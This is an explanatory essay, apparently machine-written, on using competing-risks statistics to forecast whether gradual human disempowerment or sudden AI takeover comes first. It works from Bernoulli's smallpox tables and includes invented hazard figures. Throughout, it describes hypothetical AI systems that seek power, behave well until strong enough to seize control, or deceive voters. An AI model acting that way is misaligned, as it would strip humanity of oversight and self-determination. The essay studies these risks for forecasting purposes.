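# Forecasting Whether Gradual Disempowerment or Sudden AI Takeover Comes First

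## The two pathways and the idea of competing risks

Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems. They describe two main ways this could happen. In one, human influence declines over years as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to require people. In the other, AI systems with goals of their own seize control within a short period, and nobody manages to stop them. The forecasting question is whether, if AI does end human control, it will happen slowly or suddenly.

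Statisticians would call gradual disempowerment and sudden AI takeover competing risks, because whichever happens first can prevent the other or change its meaning. A takeover would leave people no influence to lose gradually, and if they had already lost it beyond recovery, there would be no human control left to seize. A forecaster who estimates the two probabilities separately and adds them may therefore count some futures twice. The order matters for prevention too, because a measure that only stops a takeover gives gradual disempowerment more time to finish.

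### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have on the whole served people in large part because they could not run without human labor and judgment. Votes, strikes and boycotts also help, but this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because it has always been there, and AI could remove it.

In the United States, by the figures they cite, pay for labor had held at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70%. Firms hire people because they need the work done, people spend what they earn, and firms make what people will buy. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most households lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce for them. A manager who foresees this can do little about it, because a firm that keeps people in charge for their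 own sake loses business to firms that don't.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, and police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income rather than taxing their citizens much, and whose governments can more easily ignore the public. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and kept order with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, would need the public even less. A similar argument applies to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which roughly limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. That limit no longer holds once AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without people.

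Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to check another only moves the problem from one system to another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their new wealth on lobbying and advertising to keep the process going.

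This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think it is enough to make individual systems follow their designers' intentions. People might even grow richer for a long time. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that no longer produces for them.

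The historical evidence supports only part of this. Oil states show that rulers can neglect people they do not need, but those rulers were human, so this is not evidence of humanity as a whole losing its place. A small group using obedient AI to take lasting control would be a different event again. It is harder to establish that the loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", yet they list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised among the questions that researchers still have to answer. Forecasting which event comes first requires a date for each. The natural choice for gradual disempowerment is the lock-in date, after which people could no longer reverse the loss. It could pass without anyone noticing, and with elections still taking place.

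### Takeover

Paul Christiano offers a recent definition of the sudden pathway. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk, in Toronto in November 2026, and Wells (2026) reported the opening in *Driverless*. In an AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth the way humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after it, but deaths are not part of the definition, and a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived.

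In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano describes a rapid series of improvements that ends in AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. He expects that developers would quite likely lose the ability to control these systems at some point along the way. Slowing down at that stage would be painful, partly because the leading laboratories do not guard their systems well enough, so someone else could steal a system or the techniques behind it while its developer waited. The people in charge might also fail to notice in time that things were going wrong.

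The usual explanation of why an AI system would seek control rests on instrumental convergence, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, and people who can switch it off could prevent this. Such a system might behave well until it was strong enough to take control. The main difference in mechanism between the two pathways is that a takeover requires AI systems whose goals conflict with human control, while gradual disempowerment can happen without them.

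Christiano's definition describes a condition but not how quickly it arises, so a world that reached it through decades of voluntary handover might also fit. A forecast that compares slow with sudden needs a narrower definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control within a short period and people can no longer stop them. Some cases will still be borderline, and a forecaster has to decide how to classify them before assigning numbers. Christiano's own writing covers both slow and sudden scenarios. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano argued in a 2019 essay that sudden disempowerment was unlikely and described two separate dangers. One was a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that could follow as machine learning made people better at getting what they can measure. The other was that training could produce patterns of behavior that try to expand their own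 influence, and that these could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. By November 2026 Christiano was warning of a high risk of takeover within three years.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the closest philosophical statement of the contrast. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up over a long time and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock triggers a collapse. To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2035 in which manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets have already weakened every institution when a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents.

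The decisive hypothesis matches takeover fairly well. The accumulative one matches gradual disempowerment less well, because it ends in a collapse. The account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a collapse, and in their milder version the economy may be booming when people lose their remaining influence. This difference affects how easily the event can be dated. Everyone would know the day the power grids failed, but people might dispute the date of a quiet lock-in for years.

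### Bernoulli's smallpox question

A cancer patient who dies of a stroke can no longer die of cancer. For this reason, *Ten-Year Probabilities of Death Due to Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, a study of breast cancer patients in Spain, treats death from heart and circulatory disease as a competing risk. *Critical illness-related corticosteroid insufficiency during difficult weaning from mechanical ventilation* uses the term a little more broadly, for an event that either rules out another event or fundamentally alters its probability. The broader sense suits AI because a partial loss of human influence would not rule out a takeover but could well change its probability.

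According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, the Londoner John Graunt first approached a theory of competing risks in 1662, when he compared the chances of dying from various diseases. Later writers built on a calculation by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who asked in 1760 how much longer people would live without smallpox. Doctors could already inoculate children by deliberately infecting them with material from a smallpox sore. This usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed the child. Bernoulli wanted to show governments what they stood to gain from inoculation. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) established in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* that colleagues read his paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris while he was in Basel, and that it appeared in full only in 1766.

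A child saved from smallpox still faces all the other diseases of the time, and some of these children will die of them within a few years. Bernoulli accounted for these deaths year by year and found that life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months. The result and his full tables appear in the English version, Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*.

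The tables follow 1,300 newborns. Bernoulli took the number alive at each age mainly from records of the city of Breslau. Nobody had recorded the ages at which people died of smallpox, so he assumed that each year the disease attacked one in eight of those who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it attacked. On these assumptions, by the age of 24 smallpox had killed about 98 of the 1,300, other diseases had killed about 630, and 572 were still alive. Without smallpox, about 652 would have been alive, which is only 80 more, because the other 18 or so would have died of something else by then.

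### The basic terms

A forecast needs a *horizon*, the date by which an event must have happened to count. For the same children, the horizon is age 24. The *survival probability* is the probability that none of the listed failures has happened by a given date. For the children at age 24, it is 572 out of 1,300, or 44%. For AI, it is the probability that, by the horizon, people have not lost control through any pathway on the forecaster's list.

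The cause-specific *hazard* of smallpox is the rate at which it kills people who have reached a given age. In the second year of life, it killed about 12 of every 1,000 children who had reached their first birthday. By the twenty-fourth year, it killed fewer than one in 1,000 of those still alive, because nearly all of them had already had the disease. Similarly, the hazard of takeover in 2035 applies only to futures in which people still have control when 2035 begins. A high hazard late in the period can add little to the total probability of takeover if few such futures remain by then.

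*Cumulative incidence* is the probability that a given event happens by the horizon and before any competing event. *Net probability* is the probability that the event would happen by the horizon if the competing events could not happen. Forecasters easily confuse the two, and Bernoulli's figures show how much they can differ.

| Cause of death | Cumulative incidence by age 24 | Net probability by age 24 |
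|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 8% | 12% |
| All other diseases | 48% | 50% |
| Sum | 56% | 62% |

The first column gives Bernoulli's estimates of the share of children who died of each cause, which add up to the 56% who had died. The second column gives the share who would have died if each cause were the only one. If only smallpox could kill a child, Bernoulli's two assumptions imply that 12% would have died of it by age 24, because children who in fact died of other things in infancy would have lived long enough to catch it. Each figure in the second column is correct for its own hypothetical world, but their sum, 62%, is not the share of children who die in any of those worlds.

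For AI, the cumulative incidence of takeover by 2040 is the probability that a takeover happens by 2040 with no other loss of control before it. The net probability is the probability of takeover by 2040 in a hypothetical world where gradual disempowerment cannot occur. The two figures are close when both risks are small, but the gap grows as the horizon lengthens or the competing risk increases. Confusing them can mislead experts for years. *Estimating risk of encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis* studies a rare complication in kidney patients, many of whom die of other causes first. Earlier studies had used methods that in effect assumed no patient would die, which gave doctors the impression that the risk of the complication rises exponentially with years of treatment. When the researchers accounted for deaths properly, the exponential rise disappeared.

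Another weakness of net probabilities is that they rest on an assumption that can't be checked against records. To estimate deaths in a world without smallpox, Bernoulli assumed that other diseases would kill the spared children at the same rate as everyone else. He wrote that this was "undoubtedly" so, and he may have been right, but no record could have confirmed it because nobody had observed a city without smallpox. A forecaster who imagines a world without gradual disempowerment has to make the same kind of assumption with less reason to trust it, because a society that has already handed over much of its economy to AI may be easier to take over.

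### One world instead of 1,300 children

Bernoulli could treat a probability as a share of a large group, but an AI forecaster has only one world, in which humanity will lose control once or not at all. A probability here is therefore a degree of belief. Someone who puts 20% on a takeover by some date is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn where 20 of the 100 balls are red. The arithmetic is the same as for shares of a group, and a forecaster may find it useful to picture 1,300 possible futures and sort them by what happens first, as long as everyone understands that the counts reflect the forecaster's beliefs and are not data.

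The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert raised a related objection to Bernoulli's argument within months. He supported inoculation but doubted that a population average should settle the matter for a father with one son, who might lose the boy within weeks for a benefit many years away. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) presents this criticism as an early example of a subjective approach to probability. It is also relevant to AI, because humanity has only one world and cannot weigh its loss against others that were saved, as a state could weigh the children it lost to inoculation against the larger number it saved.

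The method is well established. Engineers use it for machines that can fail in more than one way, and medical statisticians have had a standard textbook treatment since 1980, according to *Understanding competing risks*. Clinicians were slow to adopt it. *Competing risks and the clinical community* found no more than three articles a year on the subject in the six most influential general medical journals between 2000 and 2010. Public forecasts about AI mostly come as separate percentages. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put an "additional" 50% on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result, and Christiano's warnings about takeover also include figures. Combining these numbers requires knowing which are cumulative incidences and which are net probabilities.

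## Defining the events so that each future is counted once

Forecasters need to define each event before either kind of probability means much. Bernoulli had little trouble with this because people rarely dispute whether a child has died, but loss of control over the future has no such clear boundary. Two forecasters who both give "disempowerment" a 20% probability may have quite different futures in mind, and survey respondents do interpret the word differently.

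### A list without overlaps or gaps

Most lists of AI dangers serve purposes other than forecasting, and their entries overlap. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists six catastrophic risks: sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, cyberattacks, environmental risk, geopolitical risk, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This list works well enough for finding safeguards, but a single future could contain four of the six risks, so forecasters can't add up their probabilities.

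*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) comes closer to what a forecaster needs. It treats each pathway as a chain of events and examines which barriers would have to fail along the way. In one chain, a hazard involving AI does real damage, the damage spreads, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale disaster follows, and the survivors cannot recover. The disempowerment chain needs no disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, lose the practical ability to shape those decisions, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Every link needs its own evidence. For instance, showing that AI could do enormous damage doesn't establish that the damage would be permanent. The paper gives no numerical estimates for either chain.

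Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints (human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment) and note that they can overlap. If humanity dies out, it has lost its civilization and its influence too, so adding the three probabilities could count that future three times. They also give a split that does add up. If E means that at least one of the endpoints occurs, and C means that AI contributes to a civilization-scale catastrophe, then

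P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Every permanent loss falls under exactly one of the two terms. The second term includes quiet disempowerment, which an analysis of catastrophes alone would miss. But the two terms do not separate sudden takeover from gradual disempowerment, because only a takeover that killed billions would fall under the first term. A bloodless one would fall under the second, together with gradual disempowerment.

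Forecasting which pathway comes first requires sorting futures by how people lost control and treating extinction as a possible later event. If AI systems take over in 2036 and the last humans die in 2050, that future counts as a takeover in 2036.

A simple way to avoid overlaps is to ask the same questions about every imagined future, in the same order, and stop at the first yes. The forecaster starts by looking for the earliest date before the horizon at which people permanently lost control of their future, whether or not they survived. If there is no such date, the outcome is "none by the horizon". If there is one, the questions are:

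1. Did AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control within a short period, so that people could no longer stop them? Then it is a takeover.
2. Did a small group of people take lasting control using AI that obeyed them? Then it is a power seizure by people.
3. Did people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without a coordinated seizure? Then it is gradual disempowerment.
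4. Did anything else end human control for good? Then it is another permanent catastrophe.

The fourth question covers whatever the first three leave out. This includes disasters unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war from which civilization never recovers, because these too would prevent a later takeover.

Power seizure by people needs its own category because it can happen even when the technology works as intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. A very capable AI system might disempower humanity if it had the wrong goals. A system that served human goals would have no reason to, but people could misuse it, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. If developers get better at making AI obedient, some probability may therefore move from takeover to power seizure, and a forecast that combined the two would not show the change.

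### Thresholds, dates and tests

Each outcome also needs a threshold, a date and a test of permanence. The table gives one workable set. The one-year limit for a takeover is a convention, and a forecaster could use six months or three years instead, as long as they set the limit before estimating the probabilities.

| Outcome | Threshold | Date | Permanence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control within one year, and no government can stop them | First day on which people could no longer stop them | No group of people has a realistic way to remove the systems |
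| Gradual disempowerment | People can no longer change the direction of the economy, the state or culture, and no coordinated seizure caused this | Lock-in date | People could not regain their influence even if most of them tried |
| Power seizure by people | A small group rules through AI that obeys it | First day on which everyone else together could not remove the group | The AI would keep the group or its chosen successors in power after a leader's death |
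| Other permanent catastrophe | Humanity dies out or civilization collapses, and no row above applies | Day on which the last realistic chance of recovery disappears | Any survivors lack the numbers, knowledge or resources to rebuild |
| None by the horizon | No row above applies | The horizon | Later evidence reveals no permanent loss before the horizon |

The requirement that no government can stop the AI systems follows Christiano's definition, as Wells reported it. Under this requirement, the takeover date could be weeks after the systems' first move and some time before anyone notices.

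The thresholds also have to specify whose control counts. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. A translator who loses her job to AI has lost some control over her life, but humanity can still decide how to use AI. The forecast concerns the control that humanity as a whole has over the direction of its main institutions.

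Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can cause the loss. This is a good reason to define gradual disempowerment by what people can no longer do. A world of competing automated companies and agencies that no human or machine steers would still meet the threshold.

### Why gradual disempowerment is hard to date

A takeover is defined as happening within a year, so a forecaster's error in dating it will usually be small. A slow loss could take decades, and each step may look reversible at the time. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations can go back to human drafters until they have all retired. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen across an economy. Once people expect AI to do a kind of work, firms and individuals stop investing in the skills for it, sometimes before the AI is ready. If anyone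 later wanted to reverse the handover, few people would still know how to do the work.

Authority could disappear in this way before anyone detects the loss, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Even for military AI alone, the paper calls for more research on a formal framework for defining gradual disempowerment. It suggests that long-term studies and methods similar to time series forecasting might reveal the loss before its worst effects.

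Better data would only partly help to date lock-in, because we can find out whether people could have taken back control in 2035 only if they try, and a contented society may not try. Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. One can be high while the other is low. Occupied countries have had almost no say in their own affairs and later recovered their independence, whereas people in a rich and peaceful society might still make many decisions after losing the means to reverse the rest.

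A forecaster can make the question more concrete with the four requirements for control that Chin and colleagues set out. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in their way. The parts of the system they rely on must have reasonably compatible goals. For a reversal, the forecaster would ask whether people could agree that they wanted one, find out which systems to change and change them, overcome resistance, and count on the officials and machines that would carry it out. If the answer to any of these is no, and nothing realistic could change it, the lock-in date has passed.

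### Three dating rules

The lock-in date fits the logic of competing risks, but it is hard to observe, so forecasters may prefer something they can look up.

An alternative is to date gradual disempowerment by when an index crosses a threshold, such as labor's share of US output falling below 20%, which anyone could check but which might not show whether people had lost control. People might live on dividends and still govern themselves with labor's share near zero, or they might lose control of the state to automated agencies while most of them still had jobs.

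Indices based on how people use AI have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, and describes the gradual disempowerment of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form. It suggests a connection between the two, since teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. If so, an increase in situational disempowerment could be an early warning of the gradual form, though it would not show that the disempowerment was permanent.

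The other alternative is public recognition, the date when most experts, governments or voters agree that people have lost control. It is likely to come late, and it may never come if AI systems shape what people read. It could also come too early, during a panic about a loss of control that people then reverse.

The choice of rule can determine the forecast. In a hypothetical example, human influence becomes unrecoverable in 2035, AI systems seize control in 2038, and people recognize the earlier loss only in 2045. Under the lock-in rule, gradual disempowerment came first, and the 2038 takeover displaced institutions that people could already no longer steer. Under the recognition rule, takeover came first by seven years. An index could give either answer, depending on whether it crossed its threshold before or after the seizure. If the forecast ended in 2036, the lock-in rule would record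 gradual disempowerment, while the recognition rule would record neither event.

The lock-in rule is the best of the three, and the other two provide evidence about when lock-in happened. However, nobody can confirm permanence at the time. People looking back might know that a government successfully shut down an AI-run agency in 2033, and that a popular and determined attempt to do the same failed in 2041. If no later attempt could have succeeded either, lock-in happened between those years. Statisticians call this interval censoring. It is common in medicine, where a tumor that was absent from one scan and present on the next appeared at some unknown time in between. The seizure of 2038 falls within the lock-in interval, so these records don't show which came first. The forecaster has to divide the probability between the two orders or report that the order is unknown.

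Waiting longer does not fully solve this. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who measures such a failure should report it only as a failure to recover by that date. Whether people will have regained control after ten years is a good question for a forecasting contest, but failing to regain it by then is a different event from losing it permanently and may be much more likely.

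### Futures that contain both pathways

Some futures will include both gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover. Doctors face a similar problem with death certificates, which list the immediate cause of death separately from the condition that led to it. A forecaster can choose among three rules for classifying these futures.

The last-trigger rule names the outcome after the event that completed the loss. It is easy to apply because a seizure is conspicuous, but this also biases it toward takeover. Thirty years of gradual delegation would count as a takeover if they ended in a seizure that lasted a week. The first-irreversible-step rule names the outcome after the earliest step that people could not undo. This rule agrees with the lock-in date and is just as hard to apply, because that step is as hard to observe as the date.

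The third option is a separate mixed category for futures in which a gradual loss of human influence made a sudden takeover possible. The forecaster doesn't have to classify these futures as either gradual or sudden, but does have to remove them from the other categories. The mixed category also needs a strict test for inclusion, because almost any takeover would depend partly on earlier reliance on AI. One possible test is whether the takeover would have failed if people had kept the influence they had in 2026.

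| Case | Last trigger | First irreversible step | With a mixed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by AI after decades of delegation | Takeover | Takeover if people could still have reversed the delegation, otherwise gradual disempowerment | Mixed, if the delegation made the seizure possible |
| Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Power seizure by people | Power seizure by people | Mixed, if most people had first lost their leverage slowly |
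| Contented voluntary handover | Gradual disempowerment once people cannot reverse it, none before that | Same | Same |
| AI-enabled pandemic followed by recovery | None | None | None |
| Slow loss reversed after ten years | None | None | None |

In the first case, the classification depends on whether people could still have taken back the work they had delegated on the day before the seizure. If they could, the seizure was the first step they could not undo. The choice of rule will move more probability from one pathway to the other the more that delegation helps AI systems seize control.

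If a few people rule through obedient AI, this is not an AI takeover, because the AI has no goals of its own. It is not gradual disempowerment either, because some people are still in control. If the rulers later lost control to their own AI systems, the forecaster would not record a second outcome, because the list includes only the first permanent loss.

The contented handover is hard to classify because nobody complains. People who could still change their minds are delegating, as they do when they hire an accountant. If they could not, they have lost part of control under the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, because they can no longer set new goals. The same is true of their children, who never agreed to the handover. A handover decided in a single referendum is neither a seizure nor a step-by-step process, so strictly it belongs under "other permanent catastrophe". A forecaster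 who finds this odd can widen the third question beforehand to include any handover without a seizure. If AI systems pursuing their own goals had deceived the voters to win the referendum, the handover would count as a takeover.

The pandemic could kill a very large number of people and still count as "none", because humanity recovers and keeps control of its future. The forecast continues afterwards, so a takeover five years later would still count as a takeover. If the forecast period ends while the survivors are still struggling, the result must remain provisional.

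The other dating rules can fail when a loss of control is later reversed. An index might cross its threshold in the third year and newspapers might announce the end of human control in the sixth, but people might regain control in the tenth. Anyone who closed the forecast at either of the earlier dates would wrongly record gradual disempowerment. If AI systems seized control in the seventh year, nobody would ever learn that people would otherwise have regained it in the tenth.

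### Is gradual disempowerment a separate event?

A forecaster could follow all these rules and still find that almost no futures count as gradual disempowerment. After Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, some critics argued online that economic and political pressure would move power from some people to others without taking it away from everyone. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power. If they had capable AI systems that really served them, they could ask those systems where a new arrangement would lead and refuse it if it would sideline them. They could do this out of self-interest, without coordinating. One critic concluded that AI systems seeking power for themselves were the only very plausible route to total human disempowerment. On this view, most of the futures that people describe as gradual disempowerment would turn out to be takeovers or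 rule by a few.

One author granted that this was a good objection and that the paper had not addressed it directly, but answered that even people with excellent advice might still have to give up a lot to avoid a race to the bottom. Another questioned how much power chief executives and prime ministers have now, since they partly serve the institutions they run. If developers align AI with those institutions, the institutions may keep their power for longer than people do.

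A defender of the paper offered a simple model. Two groups compete, each with its own AI. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The defender expected the first group to win and its humans to end up without power. The critic saw no reason for the added condition to put the second group at much of a disadvantage, because an AI that obeyed its owners could pursue power just as hard and still let them decide how to use it.

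The critic also considered what would happen if nobody yet knew how to make AI obedient. Suppose one of two companies cares about keeping people in control, and is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind the other to three months ahead. If it pauses for a month to work on safety, it still finishes first a third of the time. If that work succeeds half the time, people stay in control a sixth of the time, compared with half the time if AI were obedient without extra work. The critic attributed this large drop to misaligned AI rather than to gradual disempowerment.

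The critic thought the disagreement depended on whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or continually. Careful groups would be somewhat weaker after a one-time setback but would keep falling behind if the setback were continual. Neither side had evidence that could settle this, since no company or state has yet had to compete while run mainly by AI. The objection also supports only the claim that some people would keep power, and it gives those who don't already own or govern much little reason to expect to be among them.

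In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička instead criticizes gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, for containing only feedback that makes matters worse and giving little attention to people who fight back. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects opposing blocs to form around AI and its spread to differ among the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. The "social singularity" is the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

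The historical examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider unrest, and suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict and suppress it before it had any effect. Jedlička does not rule out either pathway. AI takeover attempts could happen regardless of public debate, and a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

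Successful resistance would raise the probability of "none by the horizon", and a conflict that one faction won with the help of obedient AI would count as a power seizure by people. A failed revolt would be some of the best evidence about the lock-in date. The definitions treat humanity as a whole, so the forecaster must also decide how to handle differences between regions. If Europe kept control of its institutions after other regions had lost theirs, the forecaster would have to ask whether Europeans could still change the world's direction or only Europe's.

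A forecaster who finds the critics convincing should still keep gradual disempowerment on the list and give it a low probability. Someone who gives it 1% can then compare forecasts with someone who gives it 30% and look for the assumption they disagree on. A co-author of the original paper said that much of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from believing it makes takeover more likely. A forecaster who sees it mainly that way can treat partial loss of influence as an intermediate stage, and count a future as gradual disempowerment only if the loss becomes permanent before any takeover.

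## Calculating which pathway comes first

The calculation requires a hazard for each pathway in each year up to the horizon. These hazards are hard to estimate well, and even a forecaster who had the right ones could go wrong by calculating each pathway's probability separately and then adding or comparing the results.

### From hazards to probabilities

A hazard is a rate per unit of time, much like an interest rate. If the takeover hazard is 0.06 per year, a takeover happens within the next hundredth of a year in about 0.06% of the futures in which people still have control. Over the whole year the figure is 5.8%, slightly less than 6%, because each takeover leaves fewer futures in which one can still happen.

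Let h₁(t) be the takeover hazard at time t, h₂(t) the disempowerment hazard, and S(t) the survival probability, which starts at 1. During a short time dt, a fraction (h₁ + h₂)dt of the surviving futures ends, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − [h₁(t) + h₂(t)] dt).

Repeating this multiplication over shorter and shorter steps leads to

S(t) = exp(−[H₁(t) + H₂(t)]).

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. H₁(t) is the cumulative hazard of takeover, which is its hazard added up over time until t, and H₂(t) is the same for disempowerment. A hazard of 0.06 per year for five years adds 0.30 to the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

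A takeover comes first at time u if people still have control just before u and a takeover then happens. The chance that they still have control is S(u), and the chance of a takeover in the next instant is h₁(u)du. The cumulative incidence of takeover is the product of the two, added up over every instant from 0 to t:

F₁(t) = ∫ S(u) h₁(u) du.

The formula for disempowerment, F₂(t), has h₂ in place of h₁. Both hazards affect both results, because S depends on both. Every future that leaves S goes into either F₁ or F₂, so

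F₁(t) + F₂(t) + S(t) = 1.

If a forecaster's probabilities for these three outcomes don't add up to 100%, either there is a mistake or some of the figures are not cumulative incidences.

*Understanding competing risks* recommends thinking of the process in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when the first event happens, and their ratio at that moment determines which event it is. If the takeover hazard is 0.06 and the disempowerment hazard is 0.005 when people lose control, the probability that they lose it through a takeover is 0.06/0.065, or 92%. Instead of integrating, a forecaster can draw a date for the first event, choose the pathway at random in proportion to the hazards on that date, and repeat this a few thousand times. This avoids giving every future both a takeover date and a disempowerment date when only one of them could happen. In medicine, assigning each patient a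 date for every cause of death has led to debates over whether someone who has died of a heart attack could, conceptually, still die of something else.

When both hazards stay constant for a period of L years, the integral becomes a formula that fits in one spreadsheet cell:

takeover first during the period = S(start) × h₁/(h₁ + h₂) × (1 − exp(−[h₁ + h₂]L)).

The last factor is the fraction of surviving futures that end during the period, and the middle one is the share of those that end in a takeover. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2020) applied the same formula to side effects in drug trials, with a single period that starts at S = 1. Real hazards are rarely constant, but the results suggest that assuming they are introduces a fairly small error. Across 186 types of side effect in 17 trials, constant hazards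 gave probabilities about 13% too high on average when the researchers took competing events into account. Ignoring competing events gave probabilities more than twice the correct level.

### The main example (invented inputs)

The example has two pathways and covers 30 years. The takeover hazard is highest in the first five years, which could happen if AI became very capable before anyone knew how to control it. The disempowerment hazard starts low and increases as people hand over more of their work and decisions to AI.

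| Years | Takeover hazard per year | Disempowerment hazard per year | People still in control at the start | Takeover first | Disempowerment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 100% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| 5–15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 72.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 15–30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 48.4% | 5.5% | 16.4% |
| Total | | | | 43.0% | 30.4% |

The combined hazard is 0.065 per year for the first five years, so the probability that people keep control throughout that period is exp(−5 × 0.065) = 0.723. They lose control in the other 27.7% of futures. Twelve in thirteen of these losses are sudden takeovers, because the takeover hazard is twelve times the gradual disempowerment hazard.

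Over the next ten years the combined hazard is 0.04 per year, which adds 0.40 to the cumulative hazard. Multiplying 0.723 by exp(−0.40) gives 0.484, the share of futures in which neither pathway has occurred by the end of the period. One of the pathways therefore occurs during these ten years in another 23.8% of futures, and since the hazards are equal, each pathway comes first in half of them.

The combined hazard remains 0.04 for the last 15 years, which adds 0.60 to the cumulative hazard and reduces survival to 0.266. Three quarters of the futures that end in this period end in disempowerment. The disempowerment hazard is now at its highest, but fewer than half of the original futures remain when the period begins, so these 15 years add only 16 percentage points to the probability that disempowerment comes first.

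After 30 years, takeover has come first in 43% of futures and disempowerment in 30%, and people still have control in the other 27%.

### The year-by-year version and its counterpart for data

A forecaster whose hazards change every year can use a spreadsheet with one row per year. Each row starts with the survival probability from the end of the previous row. Multiplying it by 1 − exp(−[h₁ + h₂]) gives the probability of losing control that year. The forecaster subtracts this probability from survival and splits it between the pathways in proportion to their hazards. In the first year of the example, the probability of losing control is 6.3%, with 5.8% from takeover and 0.5% from disempowerment, which leaves 93.7% for the second row. Summing each pathway's column gives its cumulative incidence, which matches the table exactly.

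A simpler calculation multiplies survival by each hazard directly, treating a hazard of 0.06 as a 6% probability. In this example it gives 44%, 30% and 26% instead of 43%, 30% and 27%, a small difference given how uncertain the inputs are. The error is larger when hazards are high, and a combined hazard above 1 would produce a probability above 100%.

Adding a pathway takes only another column, and leaving one out makes the others look more likely than they are. Suppose power seizure by people has a constant hazard of 0.01 per year (also an invented input). Takeover then comes first in 40% of futures, disempowerment in 26% and power seizure in 14%, with 20% reaching year 30 under human control. Stegherr and colleagues saw a similar effect in the drug trials. When they counted death as the only competing event, leaving out others such as patients stopping treatment, the side-effect probabilities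 came out 17% too high on average.

Medical researchers usually start with patient records instead of hazards, so they estimate the hazards by counting. At each time when something happens, they divide the number of events of one type by the number of patients still at risk, multiply by the share of patients who had no event of any type before then, and add the result to a running total:

F₁(t) = sum of S(just before each event) × (events of type 1) / (patients at risk).

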